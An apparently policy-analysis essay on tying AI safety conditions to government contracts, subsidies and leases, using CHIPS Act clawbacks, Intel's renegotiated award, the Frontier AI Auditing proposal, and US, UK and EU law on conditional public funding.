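By April 2026 eleven companies had collected payments for 24 milestones, all reached by their due dates. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, nine of them behind the anticipated schedule. These results are a good sign for payment after proof. They provide little evidence about the clawback, because many of the factories are years from completion. The dates are also negotiable. One company had the deadlines for two projects moved, including the clawback dates, so it could start a third sooner.

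The Act itself sets other conditions. For ten years after an award, a company may not invest in most semiconductor manufacturing in "countries of concern", including China, and there are limits on joint research with certain foreign organisations. The Commerce Department can take back the entire award if a company breaks these rules. The department's rule originally defined a forbidden expansion as adding more than 5% to the capacity of "an existing facility", which seemed to leave companies free to build new factories. The department later corrected the wording in the Federal Register. An AI safety condition that covered only changes to "an existing model" could likewise fail to cover new models.

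President Trump took office in January 2025 and in March urged Congress to get rid of the Act. Congress did not, so his administration renegotiated the awards. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced by July 2026, but the GAO counted 14 companies whose agreements had changed by April.

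Intel's terms changed the most. In November 2024 it had agreed to milestones for six projects. Nine months later the Commerce Department removed the remaining milestones and declared all six projects complete, because Intel had already spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. The government got 9.9% of the company, and Intel no longer has to report its progress on the old milestones. Intel said the deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already received. The shares did not replace the control the government lost, since it took no board seat and no special right to information.

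Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, lists the conditions that remained after Intel and the government dropped most of the terms they had negotiated. The limits on expansion abroad and joint research still apply, as do the CHIPS Act's rules on how Intel may use the money, and a breach could still lead to repayment. Intel and the government could not waive these conditions because Congress had written them into the Act.

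However, Congress can't make an agency carry out a law enthusiastically. The Act required a national semiconductor centre as part of its research programme. In August 2025 the department cancelled a $7.4 billion award to the non-profit setting up the centre, saying that the non-profit had been created illegally. A year later, the GAO found that the department still had no detailed plan for meeting the legal requirements. Enforcement can be half-hearted too. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports that the department had not assessed whether the programme needed recovery audits, which look for overpayments already made.

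Renegotiation may also make later deals harder. All About Industries' *Intel with US Government Participation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had discussed returning their subsidies if the administration asked for shares. A company that expects the government to change the terms later will value the original offer less and accept fewer obligations in return.

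### Audits and insurance as conditions of sale

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, contains the most developed proposal for putting safety terms into government purchasing. Before a purchase, governments would require an audit at a set level of assurance. They would also specify which risks the audit must cover and what accreditation the auditor must have.

Brundage and his co-authors define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

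The audit would go well beyond the Pentagon's own tests by covering a developer's security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. It might also be cheap enough for developers to accept. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer earning $30 million in profit from a two-year contract would still want the contract.

Brundage and his co-authors propose rules meant to keep auditors from going easy on the companies that choose and pay them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and a job at a developer. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, could fine them or revoke their accreditation. Audit findings would expire once the facts behind them changed, which matters for products that developers update every few weeks.

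The proposal would also have governments buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude these risks from ordinary policies. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless developers more. But the proposal describes insurance as useful mainly for everyday risks of using AI. Nobody has the data to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay.

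Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which would gain business. They still acknowledge that purchasing rules do not apply to developers who do not sell to governments, and that customers, investors and insurers may not put enough pressure on those developers. The companies that most want to avoid scrutiny could give up government work.

### What the law allows

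In the United States, a company that dislikes a condition on public money can usually only turn the money down. Free speech is an important exception. In 2003 Congress barred groups it funded to fight HIV abroad from using the money to promote prostitution, and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement. Chief Justice Roberts (2013), in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.*, distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The policy requirement was the second kind, because a group could not profess the government's belief in its funded work and then contradict it "on its own time and dime".

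Roberts admitted that the line is hardly clear, since a government can always describe its programme more broadly. In the earlier cases he compared, Congress could refuse tax-exempt status to charities that lobbied heavily, because they could still lobby through a separate organisation. But it could not forbid public broadcasters to air editorials, because the ban stopped even a station that got 1% of its budget from the government from using private money to air them.

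A duty to test models on a public supercomputer is well within the programme, while extending it to all of a developer's models reaches outside. But testing is mostly conduct, and the 2013 rule protects speech. The CHIPS Act also restricts conduct outside the programme it funds, by limiting what companies build abroad with their own money. A clause that made a developer endorse the government's view of AI risk, or stop criticising its policy, would probably be unconstitutional. Requirements to publish warnings are harder to judge. Rules on what a model may say are also harder, because courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

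Agencies also need legal authority for the conditions they impose. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19, finding that procurement law probably did not give him such broad power. An agency therefore has a stronger legal basis for requiring tests of the model it is buying than for using a small contract to regulate the whole company. Congress could remove the doubt by authorising company-wide conditions.

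Under British and European law, the issue is instead whether the privilege itself unfairly favours some companies. Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 requires public bodies to consider whether a subsidy serves a public purpose, is proportionate, and changes what the recipient does. Safety conditions fit this last criterion well, because cheap electricity is easier to justify if the developer must in return run tests it would otherwise skip. The Act also generally forbids subsidies that depend on using British goods.

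European Union law generally bans state aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member countries, unless an exemption applies or the European Commission approves the aid. The Commission can order a government to recover unlawful aid with interest. A developer could run every test it promised and still have to repay the subsidy because the government had not obtained the required approval. Developers would be wise to wait for that approval before relying on the deal.

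### Contract, order or statute

| Where the condition is written | Who can remove it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The government and the company, by agreement | The Commerce Department dropped Intel's remaining milestones after nine months |
| Executive order | The president or a successor | Trump revoked Biden's land-lease order after six months |
| Statute | Congress, or a court if it is unconstitutional | The CHIPS Act's limits on expansion abroad survived a president who wanted to abolish the Act |

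A contract is less durable than it looks, because a company will gladly consent to losing a duty. It protects the company much more than the public, since the government can't easily add a duty without the company's consent. A statute could reduce this imbalance by letting an agency write detailed tests into its contracts but forbidding it to waive them without publishing its reasons or telling Congress. The details could then change as models do, while the basic obligation stayed in place.

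If a statute is needed anyway, a general safety law is better than offering privileges for any duty that no frontier developer should be free to refuse, because a company can always decline a privilege. A general law would bind careful and careless developers alike, cost less public money, and give officials fewer chances to reward friends.

Supporters of conditional privileges can reply that agencies could act before Congress does by using the contracts and leases they already control. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a sequence in which a laboratory first publishes who can stop a system, then signs a contract that gives an outsider that power, and is later bound by law. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement before it became compulsory. Early deals could train inspectors and show which tests are worth requiring. But they could also give politicians an excuse to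 delay the law, as critics fear the White House Accord will.

Governments will still buy models and lease land after a general law passes, and they can use those deals to ask for more than the legal minimum. Offering an exemption from the law as the privilege would be much riskier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) warns that giving developers a broad shield from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.
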